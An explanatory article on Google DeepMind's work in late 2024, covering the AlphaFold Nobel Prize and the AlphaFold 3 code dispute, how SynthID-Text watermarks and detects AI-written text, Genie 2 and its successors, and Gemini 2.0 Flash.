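# Google DeepMind, October to December 2024: the Nobel Prize, SynthID-Text, Genie 2 and Gemini 2.0

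## Google DeepMind in late 2024 and the Nobel Prize for protein structure prediction

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google formed it in 2023 by merging Google Brain, an internal research team, with DeepMind, a London company that Demis Hassabis had co-founded and Google had later bought. In October 2024 Hassabis was chief executive of the merged laboratory. Its staff continued DeepMind's scientific research and also built Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot.

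Gemini is a large language model, a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is the unit of text the model reads and writes, usually a word or part of a word. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights using examples. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as clicks or code edits, to complete a task.

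The company's main news in the last quarter of 2024 ran as follows:

- **October:** the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, on the 9th, and the opening to outside developers of SynthID-Text, a watermark for AI-written text.
- **November:** the code of AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, on the 11th; and AlphaQubit, a neural network that identifies errors in quantum computers.
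- **December:** GenCast, a weather forecasting model; Genie 2, which generates playable 3D worlds; Gemini 2.0, with several prototype agents; Veo 2, a video generator; and FACTS Grounding, a test of whether a language model's answers stick to a document supplied with the question.

### The prize

The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry recognized two lines of work on proteins. Half went to David Baker of the University of Washington "for computational protein design", which had its breakthrough in 2003. Hassabis and John Jumper, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, shared the other half "for protein structure prediction", where the breakthrough came in 2020. The prize money was 11 million Swedish kronor, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *They cracked the code for proteins' amazing structures* (2024). John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton had won the physics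 prize the day before for foundational work on neural networks. Science News noted in *Work on protein structure and design wins the 2024 chemistry Nobel* (2024) that the chemistry prize was therefore the second AI prize in two days.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, generally of 20 kinds, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. That shape determines what the protein can do. Christian Anfinsen, who won the chemistry prize in 1972, had found that a protein that had been unfolded in the laboratory would fold back into the same shape, which meant that the sequence of amino acids essentially encodes the structure. Baker's half of the prize is for designing sequences that fold into a chosen shape. In 2003 his group designed a fold that nobody had found in nature, computed a sequence of 93 amino acids that should produce it, made the protein and confirmed its shape by X-ray crystallography.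 Hassabis and Jumper's half is for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence.

Researchers had struggled for about 50 years to predict a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) cites a standard estimate that a chain of only 100 amino acids could adopt about 10^47 conformations, far too many to test one by one. Measuring a single protein's structure in the laboratory can take months or years. By 2024 biologists had identified over 200 million protein sequences, but the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, held only about 200,000 entries.

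### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, uses a protein's amino acid sequence to predict the position of every atom heavier than hydrogen. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the method.

The program first searches databases for relatives of the protein, such as versions from other species. It arranges them in a table called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row per sequence and one column per position in the chain. (If a relative has a known structure, the program can use that as well.) The columns contain a hint about the protein's shape. Suppose positions 12 and 80 are far apart along the chain but touch in the folded protein. A mutation that puts a bulkier amino acid at position 12 may spoil the fit unless a second mutation at position 80 makes room for it. Across many species,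 the two columns therefore tend to vary together.

Biologists knew this in the 1990s, but for a long time it was of little use because two positions can vary together without touching. If position 12 touches 80 and 80 touches 131, then 12 and 131 will also vary together. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, contact predictions improved sharply only in 2016, when machine learning and better statistics for separating direct from indirect links raised their precision above 45%.

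AlphaFold 2 learns to interpret the alignment in training, without a hand-written rule for that separation. The first stage of the network, the Evoformer, has a stack of 48 blocks that update two tables, the alignment and a pair table whose entries encode how each pair of positions relates in space. The blocks rely heavily on attention, an operation that computes how much each item in a table should count when the network updates another item. Within every block, information from the alignment is added to the pair table, which in turn influences the attention over the alignment.

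The pair table also has to make geometric sense. The distances between any three positions i, j and k in a real object satisfy the triangle inequality, d(i,k) ≤ d(i,j) + d(j,k). The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to. This makes consistent answers easier for the network to learn, but it doesn't force the inequality to hold.

The structure module then builds the 3D shape. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid triangle of backbone atoms, with a position and an orientation. All the triangles start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module shifts and rotates them over several rounds. Links between neighbours may break during the calculation, which lets every part of the protein adjust at once without dragging the rest along. Small additional networks then predict the angles of the side chains, the parts that stick out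 from the backbone. Finally, a conventional physics calculation corrects impossible bonds, though Jumper and colleagues found that this did not make the models more accurate.

The network then feeds its output back in and runs again, which the paper calls recycling. To see what the repeated passes achieve, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate structure module for each of the 48 blocks and followed a protein through four passes, which gave them 192 intermediate structures. For one protein, LmrP, the network reached the final structure within the first few layers. For ORF8, a protein of the virus that causes Covid-19, it rearranged the pieces for many layers before settling on a structure.

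Along with the coordinates, AlphaFold 2 gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which predicts how closely the distances around that amino acid will match an experimental structure. On 10,795 protein chains released after the training data ended, the score correlated with the real accuracy at 0.76, which is high enough for a biologist to use it to judge which parts of a model to distrust.

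AlphaFold 2 became famous for its results at CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years. Entrants receive sequences whose structures laboratories have recently measured but not yet disclosed. AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The error is the square root of the mean squared distance between the predicted and measured backbones once they are aligned, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of positions. On a broader set of 3,144 newer chains, the median was 1.46 ångströms. That set is harder in one respect, because whole chains are scored and a slight error in how two halves fit together counts against every atom.

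News coverage often gave the result as "90 percent accuracy". That number comes from a different measure, the global distance test, which is the share of backbone positions that land within a set distance of the right place, averaged over several distances, typically between 1 and 8 ångströms. On the hardest targets, the best entries scored below 40 up to 2016. The first AlphaFold reached about 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 about 90 in 2020. Specialists generally regard a score of about 90 as on par with experiment, since experiments have errors too.

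### Objections to the award

AlphaFold 2 learned from the Protein Data Bank, which structural biologists had filled over decades, mostly at public expense, and one complaint is that the credit belongs largely to them. James Rothman, a cell biologist at Yale, wrote in *Starting at Go* (2023) that the achievement "was built on decades of experimental protein structure determination", and the Academy says that neither half of the prize would have been possible without it. But every other group at CASP14 could download the same data, and the best of them had a median error almost three times as large as AlphaFold 2's.

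A sharper version holds that the network merely matches patterns it has seen before. The Academy answers that a typical protein has astronomically more possible shapes than the archive has examples, and that the network has probably learned something like an energy function, meaning which distances between atoms are physically likely. This is an inference from performance, but it has some independent support. Mohammed AlQuraishi's group built OpenFold, an open reconstruction of AlphaFold 2. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, OpenFold could predict the rough geometry of beta sheets after training only on alpha helices, the other main building pattern in proteins, which a lookup table could not do. However, Jumper and colleagues report that accuracy drops substantially when the alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, so whatever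 physics the network has learned, it still needs evolutionary data to find roughly the right shape.

The 2021 paper has 34 authors, including one at Seoul National University, but only two received the prize. The Nobel rules allow at most three laureates per prize, and Baker took one of the places. The choice of the other two can be justified by their roles: Jumper led the team and is the paper's first author, and Hassabis founded and ran the company and is the paper's last author. Jumper later said that Hassabis "took a real chance" in giving him the team six months after his doctorate, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. The Lasker Award, a major American prize for medical research, had singled out the same two people a year earlier. The choice is a defensible reading of who was responsible, but the Academy's own text credits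 the design to "Jumper, Hassabis and their coworkers".

The scientific objection is that AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final structure but not how the protein folds into it, and this is correct. The network's calculation starts with every amino acid at the same point and allows the chain to break, so it does not model what happens in a cell, even though its intermediate structures might look like stages of folding. The Academy had already acknowledged this by calling folding a separate problem and awarding the prize for "structure prediction", though its press release referred more loosely to cracking a code.

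The limitation matters in practice because many proteins work by changing shape. *Exploring the Power of Machine Learning in Analysing Protein–Protein Sequences*, a review from April 2026, still lists motion, flexibility and the chemical changes that cells make to finished proteins among what static prediction does not fully capture. AlphaFold 2 is also much less accurate on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other kinds of protein chain. The Academy's claim that the problem is "largely solved" is fair for single chains, and the Academy makes this qualification in its more careful passages.

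### The dispute over AlphaFold 3

By the time of the prize, more than two million people in 190 countries had used AlphaFold 2. The Academy thought that releasing the source code publicly had contributed decisively to the model's impact, because others could test it at length. Five months before the announcement, Google DeepMind had published the model's successor, AlphaFold 3, without releasing its source code.

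Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) published *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules. Drug designers want this because most drugs are small molecules that attach to proteins. In the company's own tests, it was right about 76% of the time on pairs of proteins and small molecules, against 52% for the best alternative, according to Quanta Magazine. The paper came without code, and researchers instead got a website that ran ten predictions a day and accepted only a restricted list of small molecules.

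Within a week, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues protested in an open letter to *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. They pointed out that the website could not handle new drug-like molecules, so outsiders could not check one of the paper's central claims. The published pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm in near-English, would take months to turn into a working program. Roland Dunbrack, one of the signatories, had reviewed the paper for the journal and had repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. More than 650 scientists endorsed the letter.

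*Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, replied that the journal sometimes accepts papers without open code and weighs factors that include biosecurity, in a statement published in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). That was an odd defence, because DeepMind had never explicitly given biosecurity as a reason for limiting access, as the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* noted. The company had said that a website balanced access for researchers against commercial interests, according to a *Nature* news report that Human Progress reposted as *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. The commercial interest was Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company, which was using AlphaFold 3 in its work.

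The letter collected more than 500 signatures, and the company soon promised to release the model for academic use within six months. Isomorphic Labs dates the release of the code and weights to 11 November 2024, a month after the Nobel announcement.

The release was only partial. Anyone may download the code, under a licence that bars commercial use, but it can't make predictions without the model's weights, which are available only from Google. The company grants access to them at its "sole discretion", according to its *AlphaFold 3* request form. Only universities, non-profit bodies, journalists, government agencies and the like qualify, and the restriction covers the model's predictions as well as the weights, as The Decoder explained in *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use*. In June 2026 the instructions published with the code still required users to get the weights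 directly from Google. The release answered the letter's complaint about academic checking, at least for scientists whose requests Google approves, but it did little for small drug companies.

To help fill that gap, AlQuraishi's group started rebuilding AlphaFold 3 from its pseudocode soon after the paper appeared, partly so that people could train new versions on private data. By October 2025, before the official release of the resulting model, OpenFold3, five drug companies had agreed to train it jointly on their own structures without showing them to one another, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Its developers also hope to add water and movement, which would begin to address the complaint about static pictures. OpenFold3 provides an open route to this kind of prediction, but some of the best data for improving it is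 held privately by companies, whereas the first two AlphaFolds were made possible by the public Protein Data Bank.

### The laureates since

Both Google DeepMind winners of the prize have left the posts they held in 2024. Jumper announced on 19 June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind after nearly nine years to join Anthropic, a rival AI company (Reuters, *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*).

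On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet. He told staff that he would spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). At the time, Google's next flagship Gemini model was months late and several senior people had left. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. His title is senior vice president, not chief executive, and he reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu also co-wrote the AlphaFold 2 paper, which has 34 authors.

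## How SynthID-Text marks and detects AI-written text

On 23 October 2024, Google DeepMind released the code for SynthID-Text, its watermark for AI-written text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described the method the same day in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, a *Nature* paper that Hassabis co-wrote. Google had been using the watermark in Gemini since May, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024).

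A company can also recognise AI-written text without a watermark. It could store everything its model writes and search the archive, but then it would have to keep every user's conversations. It could also train a classifier, a program that looks for the habits of machine prose. Classifiers do badly on kinds of text they haven't seen before, and some wrongly flag writing by non-native speakers more often than writing by native speakers. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026). A watermark detector looks for a statistical pattern that the provider put into the text, rather than for features of style.

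### How the watermark chooses a token

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a program then draws one at random. SynthID-Text changes only how the token is drawn, not the model or its training.

The program first feeds the last four tokens and a secret key into a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same random-looking number. The program uses this number, called the seed, to compute a g-value for every token in the vocabulary for each round of a tournament. A g-value is usually 0 or 1, with equal chances. The g-values look random without the key, but anyone who has it can recompute them from the text.

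The next step is called tournament sampling. For a tournament of m rounds, the program draws 2^m candidates using the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter many times. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher g-value for that round advances, and the program breaks ties at random. It then pairs the winners and compares them on new g-values, repeating this until one token is left, which becomes the next piece of the text. Three rounds need eight candidates, but most of the paper's experiments use 30 rounds, which would need more than a billion candidates for every token. In practice, a program can calculate how each round changes the probabilities without running the tournament.

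A single round with three possible tokens shows the effect. Only B has a g-value of 1.

| Token | Model's probability | g-value | Probability after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 0.14 |

B loses only if neither candidate is B, which has probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so B wins with probability 0.51. A wins if both candidates are A (0.25) or if the candidates are A and C and the coin toss picks A (0.10). C wins with the remaining probability of 0.14.

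The general rule, which He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, is

p′(x) = p(x) × (1 + g(x) − G)

where p(x) is the token's probability before the round, p′(x) its probability afterwards, and G the total probability of all tokens with a g-value of 1. In the example G is 0.3, so B's probability is multiplied by 1.7 and the other two by 0.7.

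The watermark distorts the model's choices for any one seed, but another seed would have favoured A or C. Over many seeds, g(x) averages 1/2, and so does G, because each token's probability counts towards it half the time. The bracket therefore averages 1 + 1/2 − 1/2 = 1, and every token keeps its original probability on average. Since each round has fresh g-values, the same holds for all 30. Dathathri and colleagues call this property non-distortionary.

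The argument assumes a new seed for each token, but a repeated four-token sequence would produce the same seed again. The repeated bias can make a model repeat itself in loops. The program therefore switches the watermark off for any token whose four-token context has already been used in that response, which extends the guarantee from single tokens to whole responses. The guarantee doesn't cover sets of responses, so several answers to one prompt, marked with the same key, will resemble each other more than unmarked answers would. Developers can strengthen the mark by putting more than two candidates in each match, but this changes the average probabilities, and Google chose the two-candidate version for Gemini.

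### How the detector reads it

The detector needs the text and the key but not the language model. It splits the text into tokens, recomputes the g-values of the tokens that actually appear, and averages them over all T tokens and m rounds:

score = (1 / mT) × (sum of all the g-values)

Unmarked text is unrelated to the key, so its score should be close to 0.5. Tokens that won a tournament tend to have g-values of 1, so marked text scores higher. A passage of 200 tokens with 30 rounds gives 6,000 g-values. If they are independent, the score of unmarked text has a standard deviation of 0.5/√6,000, or about 0.0065. A score of 0.52 is about three standard deviations above the average, and roughly one unmarked passage in a thousand would reach it by chance.

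A marked text scores further above 0.5 when the model had more choice between tokens. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *More Haste, Less Speed* that the winner of a single round has a g-value of 1 with average probability 3/4 − 1/4 × Σp², where Σp² is the sum of the squared token probabilities. This is 65.5% for the three tokens above. If the model is 99% sure of one token and gives the remaining 1% to another, it is only 50.5%, which gives the detector almost no signal.

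Each extra round adds less evidence than the one before, because earlier rounds use up some of the uncertainty it depends on. In the example, Σp² rises from 0.38 to 0.40 after one round. Chen and colleagues found that weakening each round, by mixing in some of the unmarked probabilities, left more uncertainty for later rounds. On one small Llama model, the detector then caught 79.7% of marked 150-token passages, up from 75.1%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

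The plain average is the simplest score, but for most of their published results Dathathri and colleagues used a Bayesian detector, which learns from samples of marked and unmarked text how much weight to give the evidence. It catches more marked text than the average does, but Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta object in *TextSeal* (2026) that it has no guaranteed false-positive rate. Without one, a teacher or an employer acting on the result can't be sure how often the detector wrongly flags unmarked text.

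### What the tests found

Google tested whether the watermark affected quality by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller study, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions, all generated by Gemma, Google's family of open models. The raters showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

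A thumbs-up is a coarse measure, and Google ran the live trial itself and published only totals. Nemecek and colleagues have since tested the public code on two open models, one from Google and one from Meta. On 500 prose prompts, the watermark changed perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is to another model, by 0.3%. For Meta's model, this was less than the change from rerunning the prompts with a different random seed. These independent results support Google's claim for prose. On programming problems, Google's model did equally well with and without the watermark, but the share of correct programs from Meta's model fell from 63.8% to 60.7%. According to the averaging argument, there should be no such loss, so it may be specific to the keys or problems in that test.

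The evidence that SynthID-Text is easier to detect than other watermarks is weaker. Dathathri and colleagues compared it with Gumbel sampling, which also preserves the average probabilities but picks each token using a single formula that combines token probabilities with pseudorandom numbers. With thresholds set to flag 1% of human-written answers by mistake, they detected more of the text marked with SynthID-Text than text of the same length marked with Gumbel sampling. The difference was largest when the model's choices were predictable and small when they were varied. They also compared the stronger, distorting version of SynthID-Text with Soft Red List, which raises the scores of a secret part of the vocabulary. For the same loss of quality, they detected substantially more 200-token texts marked with SynthID-Text.

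Sander and colleagues reached the opposite ranking with their own watermark, a form of Gumbel sampling that switches between two keys so that the same prompt doesn't always produce the same answer. They report that it beats SynthID-Text at every balance between detectability and variety. Each company's watermark came out best in its own tests, so deciding which is better would take an independent comparison.

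Watermarking slows text generation only slightly. On Google's hardware, 30 rounds raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%. The two rival methods added about half as much time, but all these delays are fixed, so they make up a smaller share of the total as models grow. The paper also shows how to combine the watermark with speculative sampling, a common technique in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check. One version keeps the full speed but may make the watermark harder to detect.

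### Where the mark is weak

Short passages are harder to detect because they give the detector fewer g-values to average. At a 1% false-positive rate, Nemecek and colleagues detected 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. Chen and colleagues, using two other models, detected 73% to 75% at 150 tokens and 92% to 94% at 250, at a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. Both groups averaged g-values, so the difference probably comes mostly from the models and prompts. A detection rate for SynthID-Text therefore means little unless the kind of text is specified.

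Predictable text is a harder problem, because making it longer helps less. Google DeepMind gives the examples of asking for the capital of France or for a recitation of a Wordsworth poem, where any deviation would be an error. Code is similar. When Nemecek and colleagues tested the detector on programs, it did barely better than chance, and 25% to 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

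Changing one word can spoil the evidence from several others, because each token's g-values depend on the four tokens before it. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) calculate the effect of randomly scattered edits in *Watermarking*. A position keeps its signal only if it and the four tokens before it are unchanged. If an editor replaces 10% of the tokens, the probability of that is 0.9^5, or 59%. The detector can't identify the intact positions, so the others dilute their signal, and it needs nearly three times as much text to reach the same confidence. Edits bunched in one place do less damage. Thorough paraphrase or translation can remove most of the signal, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that people may also try to forge the mark or remove it deliberately.

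Even a perfect detector would recognise only text from providers that use a watermark, and only with the right provider's key. A low score is not evidence that a person wrote the text, because it may have come from another company's model or from an open model whose operator left the watermark out. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell who works on text watermarks, thought that if the five largest providers took part, regulators could still learn a lot, such as what share of posts on a social network is AI-generated. Estimating such a share seems a better use of watermarks than judging one student's essay, since errors about single texts matter less in an overall estimate.

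### What Google released and what it kept

The 2024 release included a working implementation of the watermark, which is now part of a widely used open-source model library, and the answers and ratings from the 3,000-question study. It also included a trained detector that labels text as watermarked, not watermarked or uncertain. The "uncertain" label lets a developer keep error rates low by leaving doubtful cases undecided.

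Pushmeet Kohli, Google DeepMind's vice president of research, told Axios that developers supply their own private key. The code lets them mark and check the output of their own models, but to recognise Gemini's they would need Google's key, which has to stay secret because anyone who had it could forge or remove the mark. Google has also not disclosed Gemini's exact settings or how it calibrates its detector, although publishing those would not reveal the key, so outsiders can test the method but not Google's use of it.

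Statisticians have built on the published method. A single score for a whole document isn't very informative when the text mixes human and AI writing, so He and colleagues developed a procedure that gives a minimum share of tokens that still carry the mark in any passage a reader selects. It remains valid even if the reader picks the passage because it looks suspicious. In *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection*, He, Shang and colleagues (2025) compared the whole spread of token scores, not just the average, with what unmarked text should produce. This improved detection for three watermarks, including SynthID-Text, and made it more robust to edits.

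### Adoption by other companies

Google also uses the name SynthID for its image, audio and video watermarks, which work differently. The image and video watermarks are faint changes to the pixels. The tournament method doesn't apply to an image, which has no sequence of tokens to choose.

OpenAI adopted SynthID's image watermark in May 2026. It puts the watermark in pictures from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, along with signed metadata in an industry format called C2PA. The metadata can hold more information, but the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* reported that OpenAI also previewed a public tool for checking images, which covers only its own products. Neither the watermark nor the metadata marks ChatGPT's text. OpenAI had built a text watermark by 2024 but decided not to release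 it, partly because even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at OpenAI's scale.

European law then pushed text watermarks into wider use. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine, as far as technically feasible. On 10 June 2026, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Under the code, signatories should put an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. They may restrict access to text detectors, for example to verified experts, while the results are still unreliable. The legal requirement took effect on 2 August, though providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December.

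Google signed the code in July. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026), Google's head of government affairs for the EU institutions, complained that the rules added complexity while the technology was still changing. Massin also said that overlapping labels could confuse people. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed too, and the European Commission counted 266 signatories by 18 November. The 200-token threshold is low for the technology. Nemecek and colleagues failed to detect most of the marked prose at that length, so a provider can follow the code and still produce many texts that a detector won't recognise.

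Anthropic announced a watermark for its Claude models in August 2026. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) calls it "a version of the SynthID-Text approach". The company uses its own key, so a detector for Claude can't identify Gemini's text. For images and other files, Anthropic attaches C2PA metadata instead of a watermark.

Anthropic's announcement drew far more protest than Google's had. The technology writer John Gruber argued in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) that a tool should never give up any clarity or quality to hide clues about where a text came from. The tests on prose don't support the fear that watermarking makes writing worse, and without the watermark the model would still have picked among the same words at random. But a writer may still object to a hidden mark on principle, and Anthropic gives users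 no way to turn it off.

Another worry is that press officers who use Claude to clean up or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on them, as Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out. Whether the mark can be detected depends on how many words Claude chooses. Light proofreading probably involves too few, but Claude chooses every word of a translation, and Anthropic confirms that translations carry the mark.

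Anthropic also states that the watermark can't identify a user. The published method doesn't embed information about users, but a company could give each customer a separate key and check which one matches a text. Nemecek and colleagues note that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was doing this, so only an independent audit could confirm Anthropic's statement.

By December 2026 Anthropic had extended the watermark to many older Claude models, though on six of them it may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Members of the public who want to dispute a result can't yet run it themselves.

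## Genie 2, Gemini 2.0 and the prototype agents

On 4 December 2024, six weeks after releasing SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind announced Genie 2, which turns a single picture into a 3D world that a person can explore with a keyboard and mouse. Genie 2 is a world model, meaning that it predicts what an environment will look like after a given action. It generates each frame of video from the frames before it and the player's latest key press. An ordinary video game instead stores its world as shapes and rules, which a program called a game engine uses to draw each frame.

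The first Genie, from earlier in 2024, generated 2D worlds. In *Genie 2*, Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues (2024) presented the new version mainly as a training ground for agents. They argued that a lack of rich and varied environments had held back the training of more versatile agents, and that a model able to generate new worlds on request could end the shortage.

### How Genie 2 generates a frame

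The user first supplies an image. In the demonstrations, Google DeepMind's image generator, Imagen 3, made this image from a written description. An encoder compresses the image into a latent frame, a small grid of numbers that keeps the main content of the picture without storing every pixel. The user then presses a key, such as W to walk forward. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, predicts the next latent frame from the past latent frames and the key press. A decoder turns this frame into a picture, the user reacts to it, and the cycle repeats with the new frame added to the history.

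The prediction uses diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to latent frames from real videos, and the network learns to remove it. To generate a new frame, the model starts with noise and cleans it up over several steps, guided by the past frames and the key press.

A model trained this way may follow the usual course of events in its training videos and neglect the key press. Parker-Holder and colleagues therefore used classifier-free guidance, a standard technique in image generation. The model makes one prediction with the key press and one without it, then exaggerates the difference:

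guided prediction = without + w × (with − without)

If w is 1, this is just the prediction with the key press, and if w is 2, the key press has twice the effect. The model also has to learn what a key should affect. For example, an arrow key should move the robot in the picture but not the trees or clouds.

### What Google DeepMind demonstrated

The announcement consisted largely of short videos in which characters opened doors, burst balloons and shot at barrels of explosives, while the model imitated water, smoke, gravity and reflections. Several videos began with the same frame and diverged as the player pressed different keys. An agent could learn from such variations how different actions play out in the same situation.

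Genie 2 could also redraw parts of a world that had gone out of view. In *Genie 2*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) compared it with Oasis, an imitation of the game Minecraft that Decart and Etched had released a month earlier. He noted that Oasis generated a completely new world whenever the player looked straight up or down. Google DeepMind did not let the public use Genie 2, though anyone could try Oasis.

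Genie 2's worlds stayed consistent for up to a minute, and most examples lasted 10 to 20 seconds. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) put Genie 2's memory for things out of view at only about 10 seconds. Both figures may be right, since a world can look consistent for a minute if the player never turns back. The examples came from the full model, which was too slow for live play. Google DeepMind also had a distilled version, a faster model trained to imitate the full one, that ran in real time with lower picture quality. The company later described Genie 3 as its first world model to allow real-time interaction, so it apparently no longer counted the distilled version.

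The demonstration closest to the stated purpose used SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that follows written instructions in 3D games. Genie 2 turned one image into a forest scene with a red door on one house and a blue door on another. When told to open the red or blue door, SIMA steered the character to the correct one with keyboard and mouse commands, while Genie 2 generated every frame. In another scene, SIMA chose among three archways by following instructions such as "Go where the plants are".

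SIMA had not seen these scenes before, so they show that it could act in a generated world. Genie 2 was built mainly so that practice in such worlds would make agents better at other things, but the scenes don't show that it does. Parker-Holder and colleagues gave no success rate for SIMA and no benchmark figures for Genie 2, so readers could not tell how typical the videos were. They did include a few failures, such as a video in which a ghost appeared in a garden while the player was doing nothing.

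### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025. It generates worlds from a text description and runs in real time, at 24 frames per second and 720p. The worlds remain largely consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of up to one minute, according to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025). A longer memory makes real-time speed harder to achieve, because the model has to take a growing history into account several times a second. Small errors also accumulate, since each frame depends on earlier generated ones. Genie 3 added what the company calls promptable world events, which let a user change the weather or introduce a new character by typing. Agents could still perform only a limited range of actions themselves.

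In 2026 Google DeepMind told a game developers' conference that Genie 3's worlds lose coherence after a few minutes, according to TweakTown's *Genie 3's AI-generated worlds fall apart after a few minutes, Google admits*. The model was therefore more useful for trying out game ideas than for making finished games.

Genie 4 followed on 28 October 2026. It generates sound, including dialogue, and users can type to direct the camera and events while the scene runs. A Gemini model breaks complicated requests into steps and adjusts them if the user changes the scene. Google first gave Genie 4 to selected testers and has since opened it to some subscribers and developers.

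Genie 4's worlds do not last longer than Genie 3's, which were claimed to last a few minutes. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported that a Genie 4 scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, but Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page gives a limit of "around a minute of continuous interaction". Since Genie 2, speed, realism and control have improved more than duration.

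Google DeepMind has also tried Genie 4 in robotics, where a Gemini model writes a plan for a robot and Genie 4 simulates the robot carrying it out. But the company's list of "future applications" still includes worlds where agents such as SIMA can learn new skills, along with filmmaking and interactive learning.

### Gemini 2.0 Flash

Google launched Gemini 2.0 on 11 December 2024, a week after Genie 2. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Pichai called it a model for the "agentic era", in which models would plan several steps ahead and act for users under their supervision. The first release was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model built for quick responses.

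The model has a sparse mixture-of-experts design, according to Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025). Some layers of such a network contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, which saves computing time. The model can therefore have many more weights than it uses for any one token.

It can take in up to 1,048,576 tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 English words, and write up to 8,192 tokens in reply. The input can include images, audio and video as well as text.

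Gemini 2.0 Flash can also call tools, such as Google Search, code execution, or functions written by a developer. The model writes a request in a fixed format, other software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model continues from there. Agents depend on this ability because a language model on its own can only produce output.

Google also advertised image and audio output, but at launch only selected partners could use either. Four months later, the model card still listed text as the standard output and described images as experimental.

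Hassabis (2024), in *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, wrote that the new model beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger model of the previous generation, on key benchmarks at twice the speed. The model card compares the two on 13 tests, including these:

| Test | What it measures | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Difficult questions in many subjects | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions written by experts | 59.1% | 60.1% |
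| LiveCodeBench | Writing Python programs | 34.2% | 34.5% |
| HiddenMath | Competition problems kept off the web | 52.0% | 63.5% |
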